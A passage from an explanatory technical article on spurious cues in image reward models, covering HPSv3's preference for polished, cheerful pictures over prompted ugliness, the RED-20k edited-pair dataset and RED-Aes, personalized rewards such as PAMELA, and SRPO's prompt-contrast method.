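| HPSv3 | yes | 38.1 |

HPSv3 gave the wrong picture the higher score more often than not, although it was the most accurate of the four reward models compared earlier on ordinary preference pairs. PickScore did about as well as GPT-5-Chat, which agreed with Qwen3-VL on 85.3% of pairs.

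The published accuracies and F1 scores imply that the picture made from the rewritten prompt was the right answer in roughly nine pairs out of ten. A model that always favoured ugly pictures would therefore do well, so BLIP's 96.5% is less impressive than it looks. HPSv3's poor result is hard to attribute to this imbalance. Guo and colleagues also measured whether each model's preference for the second picture was stronger when that picture was the better fit, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. BLIP scored 0.888 and HPSv3 0.385, so HPSv3's preference for the second picture tended to be weaker when it fitted the request.

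Another prompt was for an anti-war picture showing the horror of war. Google's Nano Banana generator produced a suitably grim image, which scored 11.9 on HPSv3. DanceFlux, a generator trained on HPSv2.1 and CLIP, made a clean picture with a warm, even happy feeling, which scored 15.0. But grimmer pictures did not always score lower. The picture from FLUX.1 Krea also kept the horror and scored 13.5, above the 11.7 for the FLUX.1-dev picture, which Guo and colleagues considered less critical.

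The preference also appears with real photographs. Guo and colleagues' 2026 conference poster gives results for 2,928 photographs with deliberate blur, distortion or similar effects. On average, HPSv3 scored clean pictures that did not fit the request 5.9 points higher than these photographs.

### Generators trained for good looks

Guo and colleagues used the same prompts to test whether training a generator to make attractive pictures makes it follow prompts less closely. A generator succeeds when Qwen3-VL rates its picture for the rewritten prompt as a better match for that prompt than its picture for the original caption. A tie counts as a failure. The last column gives the average HPSv3 score of the pictures meant to be ugly, scored against the original caption, so a high number means that they still look conventional.

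| Generator | Success (%) | HPSv3 score with original caption |
|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | 56.0 | 9.1 |
| DanceFlux, trained from FLUX.1-dev | 36.3 | 12.8 |
| SDXL | 71.7 | 4.4 |
| Playground 2.5, SDXL family, trained for looks | 58.0 | 7.1 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 70.7 | 6.5 |
| The same, trained on PickScore | 68.7 | 10.7 |
| FLUX.1 Krea | 78.3 | 7.7 |
| Nano Banana | 99.0 | 2.7 |

DanceFlux and Playground succeeded much less often than the models Guo and colleagues compared them with. The PickScore-trained version's drop could be due to chance, but its pictures became much more conventional. A generator succeeds if its picture has even a slight advantage over its own ordinary picture, so it can pass with very little of the requested ugliness.

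DanceFlux's reward included CLIP, which was good at identifying which picture matched these prompts, but the model still became worse at following them. Adding a score for matching the prompt therefore does not help if the score for looks outweighs it.

FLUX.1 Krea, which its makers tuned to their own taste rather than average taste, did best among the FLUX models. But it started from a rawer model than FLUX.1-dev did, so its success may be due more to that starting point than to Krea's choice of ratings. Nano Banana shows that a generator can make polished pictures and still follow a request for an ugly one. Google has not published how it trained the model, so outsiders can't tell why it can do both.

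A generator might fail to make an ugly picture because it does not know what one should look like. To test this, Guo and colleagues asked DanceFlux and FLUX.1 Krea to edit ugly pictures that Nano Banana had made successfully, and gave them the prompts that had asked for the ugliness. Both generators made the pictures more conventional, and the average HPSv3 score rose by 3.13 points with DanceFlux and 2.18 with FLUX.1 Krea. DanceFlux therefore removed ugliness even when it had an example to work from, though some of the rise may come from the editing process, since scores rose with both generators.

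### Happy faces for angry prompts

Guo and colleagues also tested emotion, one of the 12 dimensions, on its own. They used Nano Banana to make a happy face and then edit it to look sad, angry or afraid, keeping everything else as similar as possible. Each reward model then chose between the happy face and the edited one for a prompt that described the negative emotion.

| Model | Anger (%) | Fear (%) | Sadness (%) |
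|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP | 96 | 79 | 95 |
| HPSv2 | 70 | 64 | 88 |
| ImageReward | 55 | 49 | 77 |
| HPSv3 | 19 | 32 | 44 |

In one set, HPSv3 gave the happy face 14.6, the sad one 12.8, the angry one 11.4 and the frightened one 10.6.

This comes close to a single-change test, but the happy face was always the original and the others were edited, so any damage from editing would lower only their scores. The double rewriting that Reber and colleagues used for text would correct for this by editing the angry face back to a happy one and comparing that version with the angry face. A smile may also make a face more attractive, and HPSv3 gives attractive faces higher scores, so the preference for happiness could partly reflect that bias.

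Generators trained on such scores may learn to make people look happier than the prompt requests. DanceFlux usually made neutral or happy faces when a single phrase in the prompt asked for a negative emotion. When BLIP was used to score how well faces showed the requested emotion, DanceFlux scored 0.27 for anger, compared with 0.51 for FLUX.1-dev, and 0.61 for happiness, compared with 0.50. Guo and colleagues call this "toxic positivity" and worry that constant cheerfulness sets unrealistic norms for how people should feel, but they did not test its effect on viewers.

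### *The Scream* and other paintings

HPSv3 scores Edvard Munch's *The Scream* at 5.23 and Henri Matisse's *Luxe, Calme et Volupté* at 1.73. Polished machine-made pictures typically score between 10 and 15. Nano Banana's pictures for the ordinary captions average 12.1 with a standard deviation of 2.98, so the Munch is 2.3 standard deviations below that average and the Matisse is 3.5 below. Some paintings score below zero, including a landscape at −4.28. Some reward models scored about 10,000 paintings from LAPIS, a collection of artworks rated by the public, lower on average than pictures from early image generators such as DALL-E mini.

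These scores do not prove that HPSv3 wrongly rates great art as bad. A painting's fame depends on its history and influence as well as its looks, and many people might choose a glossy sunset over *The Scream* for their own wall. Guo and colleagues did not ask people which they would choose. HPSv3 was also trained mostly on generated images, so it may be unreliable on photographs of old paintings.

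The scores are also hard to compare because the captions differed. Each painting was scored with a factual caption written by a language model, and the machine-made pictures had other captions. A Bradley–Terry model learns from pairs of pictures for the same prompt, so its training does not determine how scores for different prompts compare. Five points might be a high score for a caption describing a screaming figure on a bridge. A fairer test would score the painting and a polished machine-made picture with the same caption.

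Guo and colleagues argue that the cause of the low scores matters little, because a generator trained on the scores will learn to avoid deliberately ugly styles anyway. Training compares pictures made for the same prompt, so this is true if a polished picture scores higher than an ugly one for that prompt. If every picture for the prompt scores low, the low scores don't discourage the ugly style.

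A low score may even predict public taste accurately. *We Built a Salon, We Called It Alignment*, a paper from an ICML 2026 workshop, gives Manet's *Olympia* as an example. A reward model trained on Parisian taste of the 1860s would have scored it below the academic paintings of the day, which would have matched public opinion then but not the painting's later reputation. The paper argues that fitting a generator to present taste suppresses the kind of picture that people first reject and later admire. But people also reject most bad pictures, so a low score doesn't show that a picture will later be admired.

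### Average taste or misread prompts

Guo and colleagues object to imposing a population's average taste on everyone. They accept that such a taste exists and do not criticize reward models for measuring it badly. They argue that training for average taste serves "an imaginary, abstract person" instead of the user who typed the prompt, and that a clear instruction should take priority over general taste. They also fear a feedback loop in which people get used to polished pictures and choose more of them, and those choices become training data for the next reward model.

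The alternative explanation is that the reward models do not process the prompt properly. Su, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling*, tested this by keeping the picture fixed and changing the text. A reward model had to judge, for example, whether a caption gave the right number of objects or their correct positions. HPSv3 averaged 76.5%, compared with 89.4% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the vision-language model they give as its base. Other accounts give the older Qwen2-VL-7B as the base, so part of the gap may be a difference between those two models. In their own training runs, another model also got worse at these tasks when they trained it on preference pairs, which supports the main finding.

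Su and colleagues divide a reward score into two parts:

score(picture, prompt) = looks(picture) + match(picture, prompt)

where "looks" is the picture's average score over all prompts and "match" is whatever the particular prompt adds or takes away. A conventional picture can beat an obedient one for either of the disputed reasons. Suppose it leads by 10 to 5 on looks. If the model reads the request and gives the obedient picture 4 points for the match and the other picture 1, the totals are 11 and 9, and the conventional picture still wins. If the model ignores the request and gives both 2 points, the totals are 12 and 7. The winner is the same, but only the second model has failed to read.

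Changing the prompt distinguishes a reward model that ignores the prompt from one that uses it. The first gives the conventional picture a 5-point lead with any prompt. The second should give it a larger lead with the original caption than with the rewritten one. For each pair of pictures, Guo and colleagues collected the four scores needed for this comparison, one for each picture with each caption.

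The evidence so far suggests that poor reading is not the whole explanation. HPSv3 did better on Su and colleagues' reading tests than the older preference models, which averaged between 63.8% and 68.5%, yet it did worst with the ugly pictures. PickScore had the lowest average on the reading tests but did best of the preference models with the ugly pictures. If reading were the main problem, the order on the ugly pictures should be closer to the reverse. A heavy weight on looks would explain HPSv3's result better. Still, a model could be good at counting objects and poor at recognising a requested blur.

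### What people's overall ratings depend on

*What Makes a Good Generated Image?* (Parthasarathy, Collins and Stephenson, AAAI 2026) offers one explanation for the weight image rewards put on looks. More than 40 AI researchers compared pairs of generated images on aesthetics, style, composition, anatomy, artefacts and whether the requested objects were present, then gave an overall verdict. These verdicts correlated strongly with every attribute except the presence of the requested objects. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's overall verdicts, by contrast, closely followed that attribute.

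A reward model trained on such verdicts would learn to give looks a lot of weight and requested objects very little. People may still care about getting what they asked for, but if both pictures in most pairs contain the requested objects, the presence of those objects can't decide many verdicts. Ordinary comparisons may include too few cases in which the prettier picture ignores the prompt. The raters also judged pictures for prompts from a standard collection, not for their own requests, and only one person rated each pair.

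The people who chose between the training pictures may also matter. PickScore and the first HPS learned from the choices of people using image generators, about 5,000 and 2,659 users respectively, while HPSv2's labels came from 57 people. Someone who typed a prompt has a reason to care whether the picture follows it. This may be why PickScore and the first HPS did better with the ugly pictures than HPSv2.1 or HPSv3, but the four models also differ in size, age and training method.

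### Applying the three tests

For an ordinary prompt, sharpness would probably pass the single-change test, because most people would prefer the sharp version of a holiday photograph. For a prompt that asks for blur, the 18 people in Guo and colleagues' check said which picture fitted the prompt better, not which one they would rather receive. It is reasonable to assume that people want what they ask for, but this experiment didn't measure that.

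HPSv3 fails the transfer test because it gives higher scores to clean, cheerful pictures even when the prompt asks for the opposite. A clean, cheerful look matches people's taste for some prompts, but it is a spurious cue for these.

DanceFlux provides evidence for the pressure test, since training it on rewards that included HPSv2.1 raised its HPSv3 scores and made it follow prompts less closely. A user study described below found that optimising for HPSv3 can make pictures less popular even for ordinary prompts. This weakens Guo and colleagues' assumption that the reward models accurately reflect average taste. HPSv3 may predict average taste fairly well among existing pictures, but optimising a generator for it may still produce pictures that match that taste less well.

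### Scoring the match separately

If the problem is that a single score mixes how good a picture looks with how well it matches the prompt, developers can train or score the two separately. Su and colleagues trained a small reward model on a mix of ordinary preference pairs and pairs that match the same picture with one correct and one wrong caption. The picture's appearance is identical within each of these caption pairs, so the model can lower its loss on them only by using how well the caption fits the picture. Its accuracy on ordinary preferences was 66.3%, almost the same as HPSv3's 66.8%. When it picked the best of 50 pictures from the generator SD-Turbo, 64.5% of its choices contained what the prompt described, compared with 62.4% for the next-best reward model.

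That improvement applies to requests about objects, colours, positions and numbers. The added captions did not include requests for murky light or a sad mood, so we don't know whether the method helps with pictures that are meant to be ugly.

Some developers now use a separate reward for following the prompt. Ban and colleagues added their checklists because their preference reward does not explicitly check whether a picture follows the prompt. *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report* (2026) describes a prompt-matching reward that ignores aesthetics, and adds a second reward for aesthetics. The matching reward checks objects and their number first, then attributes such as colour and material, then positions and actions. That list does not include blur or mood, and the aesthetic reward favours realistic lighting and fine texture. A picture that is murky and smeared because the prompt asked for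 it could therefore still lose points for aesthetics without gaining many for matching the prompt.

Guo and colleagues would let users set how strong the aesthetic preference is. They also tried negative guidance, which steers a generator away from listed qualities such as sharpness while it makes the picture. This sometimes produced better ugly pictures than Nano Banana did, but it needed careful tuning.

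### Rewards for one person's taste

Another way to avoid rewarding only average taste is to personalize the reward for each user. In *Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste*, Maerten, Verwiebe and colleagues (2026) collected about 70,000 ratings of 5,077 generated pictures, with 15 people rating each picture. Their reward model, PAMELA, uses the picture, the prompt, some facts about the user, such as age, and a numerical profile learned from that user's ratings. After a new user rates 15 pictures, PAMELA builds their profile by blending the profiles of people with similar tastes.

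On new users, PAMELA's rank correlation with each person's ratings averaged 0.45, compared with 0.40 for HPSv3. The hardest cases are pairs of images on which two users disagree. A score that is the same for everyone gets half of these cases right, because it must be wrong for one of the two users. PAMELA got 61.4% right for users it had trained on and 55.2% for new ones, so 15 ratings from a new user show only a little about how that person's taste differs from other people's.

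Maerten and colleagues then had a language model repeatedly reword prompts to raise a chosen score, and asked people to compare 7,650 pairs of the resulting pictures. The table converts the published Elo ratings into expected win rates against the picture from the original prompt.

| Score used to reword the prompt | Elo rating | Win rate against original prompt (%) |
|---|---|---|
| PAMELA, for the viewer's own taste | 1065 | 57 |
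| PAMELA, for another user's taste | 1038 | 53 |
| None | 1016 | 50 |
| HPSv3 | 959 | 42 |
| Q-Align, a general quality score | 922 | 37 |

Nearly half of PAMELA's advantage remains when it is set to another person's taste, so that part comes from being a better general guide. Personalization adds 27 points, which corresponds to winning about 54% of direct comparisons. The study covers 18 prompts and six users, all of whom were in PAMELA's training data.

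Taste can also differ between groups. When Maerten and colleagues averaged the profiles of younger users, PAMELA steered images towards more saturated colour. They conclude that general reward models have learned the taste of whichever groups dominated the ratings. Their examples make that plausible, but they did not examine who rated the pictures used to train those models.

Some methods need less data about each user. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) describes a reward that is a weighted sum of several existing scores, with the weights fitted to a user's choices. It predicted the choices of simulated users, and of real people in PickScore's data, better than any single score did. *Personalized Reward Modeling for Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) presents a model that reads a few of a user's past choices, writes out the criteria the user seems to follow, and applies them to a new pair of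 images without further training.

A user who asks for an ugly picture still may not get one, because their request can conflict with their usual taste. Someone who likes sunny landscapes may need a bleak one for a poster about drought. PAMELA's results show such a conflict. Given a prompt for mossy rocks floating in the clouds, "inspired by surrealist art", it steered the picture towards photographic realism, which Maerten and colleagues count as a strength. Its training ratings measured how good each picture looked on its own, not how well it followed a prompt. A reward fitted to several scores could do better if one of them measures how well the picture matches the prompt, but a fixed weight for that score, learned from a user's ordinary requests, might still be too small for an unusual one.

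## Edited image pairs for training aesthetic scorers

Image-editing models can change one part of a picture from a written instruction and leave most of the rest unchanged. Developers can use them to make training pairs in which both pictures show the same subject, so that a preference for sunsets over vases, for example, can't affect which picture people choose. An aesthetic predictor trained on such pairs should rely less on subject or style than the LAION predictor does.

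### How an editor makes a pair

A few lines of ordinary code can make some edits, such as raising a photograph's saturation by 20%, blurring it or cropping it, and apply them the same way to every photograph. Researchers have long trained scorers of technical quality on photographs with added distortion, which don't need people to label them because more distortion is worse.

An editing model can remove a lamp post or turn noon into evening, which code of this kind can't do. *Order within Chaos* (2026) describes a common procedure for editing part of a picture. The model encodes the picture in a compressed form and generates new content inside a chosen area over many steps. At each step it resets everything outside that area to match the original. After the last step, it decodes the result into pixels.

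The two images in an edited pair often differ in more than the chosen attribute. In one published example, an editor removed a large overhead structure from a photograph of an aircraft. The edited picture also had softer shadows and a more vivid sky, and the written assessment listed all three changes as improvements.

### How RED-20k was built

That example comes from RED-20k, a dataset of edited pairs that Jia, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Absolute Scores*, built at the Chinese company Xiaomi. They used it to train a scorer called RED-Aes. Their method needs no human labels:

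1. Three vision-language models (Qwen3-VL-235B, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and GPT-5) score the looks of 500,000 source images from 0 to 10, and a voting rule combines their scores.
2. Qwen3-VL looks for weaknesses in each picture and writes one instruction to correct them.
3. Five editors carry out the instruction: Qwen-Image-Edit, FLUX2, LongCat-Image, Nano-Banana and Seedream-4.5.
4. Qwen2.5-VL and GPT-5 check whether each edit follows the instruction, changes too much or looks unnatural. An edit needs at least 7.5 points out of 10, and a source image stays only if four of its five edits pass.
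5. The three models from the first step compare each remaining edit with its source and estimate how many points it gained or lost. A pair stays only if all three see an improvement, and one of the source's remaining edits then enters the dataset at random.

On average, 63.7% of edits passed the fourth step. In the fifth, three judges decided whether each edit had helped or hurt, and any two of them agreed about 68% of the time. With only two possible verdicts, at least two of the three must agree, so the published rates imply that all three agreed on about 52% of image pairs. Three judges guessing at random would all agree on 25%.

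Five people, including professional designers, rated 500 of the finished pairs. The judges' estimates of the change from source to edit matched the people's more closely than scores of single pictures did, with rank correlations of 0.7379 and 0.6843. But rank correlation depends only on order, so it would be the same if the judges had overrated every edit by half a point. The check therefore can't rule out a general preference for edited pictures.

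### Three stages of training

The main version of RED-Aes starts from Qwen2.5-VL-7B. In the first stage, it learns two tasks from RED-20k. In one, it compares a source image with its edited version, explains the differences and predicts the change in score. In the other, it predicts the change in score from only the source image and the edit instruction. Adding the second task raised the average rank correlation with human ratings from 0.581 to 0.622 in a test of this stage.

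The second stage uses 200 single pictures to teach the model to give a score out of 10. Jia and colleagues say this stage teaches only the format and adds no new knowledge about aesthetics. Their results cast some doubt on this, because the finished model's average correlation rose from 0.684 to 0.732 when they used 200 calibration pictures instead of 100.

The third stage uses reinforcement learning on groups of up to eight pictures, each consisting of a source and its edits. The researchers made these groups from 1,000 sources, with seven instructions for each and a randomly chosen editor for every instruction. Here the judges had only to agree on the direction of the change, so an edit could make the picture worse. RED-Aes scores each picture separately, six times over. For each score, the training algorithm calculates the model's agreement with the judges about every other picture in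 the group:

agreement = tanh(|δ|) × σ(d × δ / 0.1)

Here δ is the judges' difference between the two pictures, and d is the model's score for this picture minus its average score for the other one. The first factor, tanh(|δ|), rises from 0 towards 1 as |δ| grows, so pairs that the judges consider further apart get more weight. The second factor is close to 1 when d and δ clearly have the same sign and close to 0 when they clearly have opposite signs. The reward is the average agreement over the other pictures.

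For example, suppose the judges score one picture a full point above another. The model earns 0.67 for putting that picture ahead by 0.2 points and 0.09 for putting it behind by 0.2. If the judges' scores differ by only 0.1 points, the same two answers earn 0.055 and 0.045, so training barely favors the right one. This weighting keeps noisy labels on close pairs from dominating training. Without it, the average correlation fell from 0.732 to 0.702.

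The weighting also means that the reward cannot train the model to give equally good pictures equal scores. When δ is zero, the agreement is zero whatever the model answers, so a model that scores one of two equally good pictures three points higher receives no penalty.

### Edits of one picture or unrelated pictures

In the experiment most relevant to spurious cues, Jia and colleagues changed only the third stage. They had the model compare edits of the same picture in one version, and shuffled the pictures in the other so that it compared unrelated ones. The table gives average rank correlations with human ratings on three public photo collections, and results for different types of edit. Content edits change what the picture shows, for example by removing an object, and quality edits change properties such as colour.

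| Training pairs | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Both types of edit, same picture | 0.6758 |
| Both types of edit, unrelated pictures | 0.6532 |
| Both types in the first stage, quality edits only in the third | 0.6543 |
| Quality edits only | 0.6421 |
| Content edits only | 0.6315 |

The drop of 0.0226 from shuffling is much larger than the variation between repeated training runs (about ±0.003), and it appears in all three collections. Jia and colleagues attribute it to spurious correlations such as category preferences, which a model can learn from comparing a landscape with a portrait but not from comparing two versions of the same landscape.

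That explanation is plausible, but less reliable labels could have had the same effect. The judges compared each edit directly with its source but never compared unrelated pictures. Any difference between the labels of two unrelated pictures must therefore come partly from the scores of single pictures, which agreed less well with people. The researchers could separate the two explanations by checking how often each version of the scorer agrees with people on pairs within one category and on pairs across categories, as in the study of pop and jazz described earlier.

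The results by type of edit suggest that a scorer trained on a narrow set of pairs learns only some aspects of aesthetic quality. A model trained only on quality edits learns about colour and light but little about clutter or a badly placed subject. Leaving content edits out of the third stage alone lowered performance about as much as shuffling did.

### Pairs that teach indifference

Every pair in RED-20k is meant to teach a scorer what makes a picture better or worse. Developers could also use edited pairs to teach a scorer to ignore a change, by slightly altering the saturation, sharpness or framing and labelling the two versions a tie. Like two of the kinds of rewritten text pair described earlier, the first kind of image pair changes quality and the second changes a cue. The tie loss that Srivastava and colleagues used for text would work for images unchanged, because it depends only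 on the difference between two scores.

The two aims can require different labels for the same pictures. Suppose a photograph of a fishing harbour exists in three versions: the original, one with 20% more saturation and one with 80% more. The votes in this table are invented.

| Pair | People's choice | Label for learning what improves a picture | Label for learning indifference |
|---|---|---|---|
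| Original and +20% | 60% choose +20% | +20% wins | tie |
| Original and +80% | 80% choose the original | original wins | tie |
| +20% and +80% | 86% choose +20% | +20% wins | tie |

With the original's score set to zero, a Bradley–Terry model trained on the votes gives the mild version 0.41 points and the garish one −1.39. A model trained on the ties gives all three the same score. This removes the reward for saturation, but also the penalty for garish colour.

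So the first kind of pair can also correct a runaway preference, provided that some versions are edited too far. A scorer trained only on modest improvements in colour may continue the trend, as the length rule did with long stories. Pairs in which the +80% version loses provide evidence against that trend. The labels must also fit the picture. The same 20% increase might improve the harbour photograph but spoil one of a foggy morning, and a single rule for both would turn a preference about one photograph into a spurious cue for the other.

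Labelling a pair as a tie makes sense when people don't notice or don't care about the edit, such as trimming 2% from the edge of a landscape. It also makes sense when the edit changes something the score isn't meant to measure. For example, a composition scorer should give all three harbour images the same score, even though people prefer one of them.

Few published studies train image scorers on ties of this kind. The closest example is from Ban and colleagues, who randomly changed the colours of the training images for their Arena reward model by up to 5%. They also shifted the hue slightly and added faint noise, but kept the original vote.

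Changes this small probably have little effect on a strong colour preference. Suppose the saturation gap between the pictures in a pair has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Altering each picture by up to 5 points adds noise with a standard deviation of about 4.1 to that gap. In a simple linear model, this shrinks the weight on saturation by a factor of

20² / (20² + 4.1²) ≈ 0.96

The model would keep 96% of its preference. Ban and colleagues do not report results without the colour changes, so the changes' actual effect is unknown.

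*EditReward* (2025), which presents a reward model for edited images, uses ties for a different purpose. It takes pairs that people rated equal overall although each picture was better on one criterion, and enters each pair twice, once with each picture as the winner. In a Bradley–Terry model with a single score, two opposite labels have the same effect as a tie with double weight. Because the two pictures have different real merits, the pair trains the model to balance those merits rather than to ignore a spurious cue.

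Medicine provides better evidence that training on edited images can make a model rely less on a spurious cue. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026) studies classifiers that had learned to use an X-ray's view as a shortcut to the diagnosis because the two were correlated in the training data. Adding copies of the X-rays edited to show a different view reduced this reliance without making the classifiers worse at their task. A patient's diagnosis does not depend on the view, so the edited copy's label is certain. For aesthetic scorers, someone has to check whether the edit changes how people judge the picture.

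### Scoring one picture under two prompts

Another way to remove a preference is to change the prompt instead of the picture. *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2025), from Tencent, introduced this approach as Semantic Relative Preference Optimization (SRPO). Without retraining the reward model, SRPO scores the same picture twice, once with a phrase for a wanted quality added to the prompt and once with a phrase for an unwanted quality. The reward is the first score minus the second.

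The earlier division of a score into looks and match explains what this does:

score with phrase 1 − score with phrase 2 = match(picture, prompt 1) − match(picture, prompt 2)

The looks term is the same in both scores, so it cancels when one is subtracted from the other. Suppose a glossy picture gets 5 points for looks and a natural one gets 3. With "Realistic photo" before the prompt, the glossy picture gets 1 point for the match and the natural one gets 2, for totals of 6 and 5. With "CG Render" before the prompt, the match points are 2 and 1. Subtracting the "CG Render" score from the "Realistic photo" score gives −1 for the glossy picture and +1 for the natural one, so the natural picture now ranks higher.

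The subtraction should remove a colour preference that has nothing to do with the prompt. Shen and colleagues report that HPSv2 favours reddish tones, PickScore favours purple pictures and ImageReward favours overexposed areas. They argue that averaging these rewards only balances one bias against another, while the subtraction removes what a single reward model favours under both prompts.

They trained FLUX.1-dev with HPSv2.1 as the reward model. Ten trained annotators and three experts then rated pictures for 500 prompts, with five annotators per prompt. The table shows the share of "excellent" ratings and the average HPSv2.1 score.

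| Training | Realism (%) | Aesthetics (%) | Overall (%) | HPSv2.1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.2 | 9.8 | 5.3 | 0.289 |
| DanceGRPO, an existing method | 5.3 | 8.5 | 3.7 | 0.297 |
| Direct-Align, without the contrast | 5.9 | 8.7 | 3.9 | 0.294 |
| SRPO, with the contrast | 38.9 | 40.5 | 29.4 | 0.289 |

SRPO adds the prompt contrast to Direct-Align, the team's technique for applying a reward at early steps of image generation. Without the contrast, training raised the reward score but slightly lowered people's ratings, a pattern typical of reward hacking. With it, the ratings rose sharply while the ordinary HPSv2.1 score did not change. The contrast therefore accounts for most of the improvement, although SRPO also applies the reward and the penalty at different steps.

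The size of the gain depends partly on how the annotators rated the pictures. They judged realism by comparing each picture with the others, and were instructed to deduct marks for oily surfaces, over-saturated colour and overly simple textures. A contrast between realistic and artificial pictures directly targets those faults. The criteria for aesthetics were broader, including whether a picture was good enough to use as wallpaper, so the rise from 9.8% to 40.5% is better evidence that people liked the results. Only a quarter of the prompts were for photos, and the table does not show whether drawings and paintings lost some of their style as the generator became more realistic.

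The subtraction cancels only what the two prompts have in common. If the reward model associates the word "realistic" with grainy, muted pictures, training will add grain and mute the colours. Shen and colleagues also mention scaling the two scores differently, or combining them as

(1 − k) × score with phrase 2 + k × score with phrase 1

In this version the two weights add up to one, so the looks term keeps its full strength in the reward. A large k increases the contrast's relative weight but removes none of the original preference.

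The method also depends on the reward model's vocabulary. It worked best with "painting", the most frequent such word in HPSv2's training prompts. "Cyberpunk" is much rarer in those prompts, and training with it left grid-like marks in the pictures.

Aesthetic predictors don't read a prompt, so for these Shen and colleagues subtract the score of a slightly noisy copy from the picture's score. This cancels preferences that the noise doesn't affect, such as one for warm colour. A preference for smooth surfaces would probably survive, because noise makes a surface less smooth. The researchers illustrate this version of the method with example pictures but give no ratings for it.

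### Editor traces as new cues

An edited picture can differ from its original even where the editor was supposed to change nothing, and those differences can tell the two apart. Scoring one picture twice avoids this because the pixels are identical. *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (2026) traces the problem to the decoder, which rebuilds the whole picture and subtly alters the parts outside the edited area. Passing real photographs through the encoder and decoder of Stable Diffusion 1.4 without editing them produced changes much like those in edited pictures. The changes were largest in finely detailed pictures. *Order within Chaos* explains that some editors can also leave a seam around the edited area, because resetting the compressed picture is not the same as restoring the original pixels.

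These traces are harmless if edited pictures win and lose equally often. In the first stage of RED-Aes, however, edited pictures may nearly always win, since Jia and colleagues write that they kept only pairs in which the edit improved the picture. If so, a scorer could predict every winner from the decoder's trace, or by choosing the second picture, which is always the edited one. One of their published examples, a blurred cocktail with a label of −1.42, contradicts this selection rule. It is unclear how many such pairs the dataset contains.

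Several features of the training reduce the risk. The researchers shrink the pictures to 448 by 448 pixels, which should hide some of the finest traces, and they don't retrain the part of the model that processes the image. The third stage includes edits that made pictures worse. Using several editors also keeps one editor's peculiarities from dominating. With a single judge, going from one editor to five raised the average correlation from 0.594 to 0.634, though the greater variety of edits could also explain the gain. But even with five editors, the edited pictures have been through a decoder, unlike their sources.

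A scorer could do well on public collections and still give edited pictures extra points, because those collections consist of ordinary photographs, where an editor's trace seldom appears. A direct test would pass photographs through an editor with the instruction to change nothing, then compare the scores before and after. The same pairs, labelled as ties, could train the scorer to ignore the trace. Another option is to edit each picture twice, so that both versions have been through the editor, adapting the double rewriting that Reber and colleagues used for text.

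Testing with the same editor that made the training pairs would be circular. The chest X-ray study uses different generators for training and testing, because a classifier could otherwise appear robust just by learning to agree with one generator's edits. Edit quality can also vary by attribute, as Mannering and colleagues acknowledge about their edited faces.

### The tastes of judges and raters

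In RED-20k, Qwen3-VL decides what is wrong with an image, writes the instruction to correct it and helps judge the result. If it treats muted colour as a flaw, it can write an instruction to strengthen the colour and then favour the edited image for that change. The other two judges can veto the pair, but one is from the same model family, and the veto does not help when all three favour stronger colour.

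Another published pair, showing a couple in front of a Ferris wheel, looks like an example. The edited version has almost the same framing but more contrast, slightly richer colour and sharper hair and fabric. The label is +0.28. Many people might agree with it, but a developer who wanted to remove a preference for saturation and sharpness would label the pair a tie.

The ranking reward can enlarge such a preference. If a pair with a difference of 0.28 appeared in the third stage, RED-Aes would receive a reward of 0.19 for scoring the sharper version 0.28 points higher, and 0.26 for scoring it a full point higher. The reward keeps rising as the gap between the scores grows, although the model's other comparisons in the group limit how large the gap can get.

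*Fooling the LVLM Judges* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) provides independent evidence that vision-language judges respond to simple changes in light. The study asked eight models to score how well 500 generated pictures matched their prompts, before and after edits that did not change what the pictures showed. Brightening the pictures raised GPT-4.1-mini's scores by an average of 5.9% across four kinds of picture. The increase was about the same when the judge was told to ignore superficial changes (6.2%) or asked to reason step by step (5.7%). Qwen2.5-VL-32B, a smaller relative of one of the RED-20k judges, scored brightened pictures of people 4.9% higher, but GPT-4o scored them 2.2% lower.

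Brightness has little to do with whether a picture contains two balloons, so these are clear cases of a spurious cue. The judges in RED-20k had a different task, in which brightness can legitimately matter, and most of them are newer models. Hwang and colleagues therefore show that such a fault is possible, but not that RED-20k has it. Repeating their test with the aesthetic question, and asking people about the same pairs, would show how much more strongly the judges prefer brightness than the public does.

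On five collections of human ratings, none of which were in its training data, RED-Aes had an average rank correlation of 0.732, compared with 0.674 for the combined scores of its three judges. It therefore did more than reproduce the judges' scores. The judges may be more accurate when they compare two versions of a picture than when they score one alone, which would fit the 500-pair check.

The human ratings in those collections are also biased. Jia and colleagues trained RED-Aes further on AVA, the contest photographs that also make up most of the LAION predictor's training data. This raised its correlation with AVA's ratings from 0.770 to 0.823, but lowered its average correlation across all five collections to 0.681 and its correlation with one of them, AADB, from 0.775 to 0.590. The people who rated each collection may have different tastes, or they may have rated different kinds of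 photograph in different ways.

A high correlation is therefore good evidence that a scorer agrees with these raters, but it can't expose a cue that the raters share. If AVA's photographers gave extra points for vivid skies, a scorer that did the same would correlate better with their ratings. The published tests of RED-Aes also use fixed photographs, so they cannot reveal bias substitution, where removing one cue leads a generator to exploit another. To test for bias substitution, developers would need to train a generator on the score and ask people whether its pictures had improved or had only become sharper and brighter.
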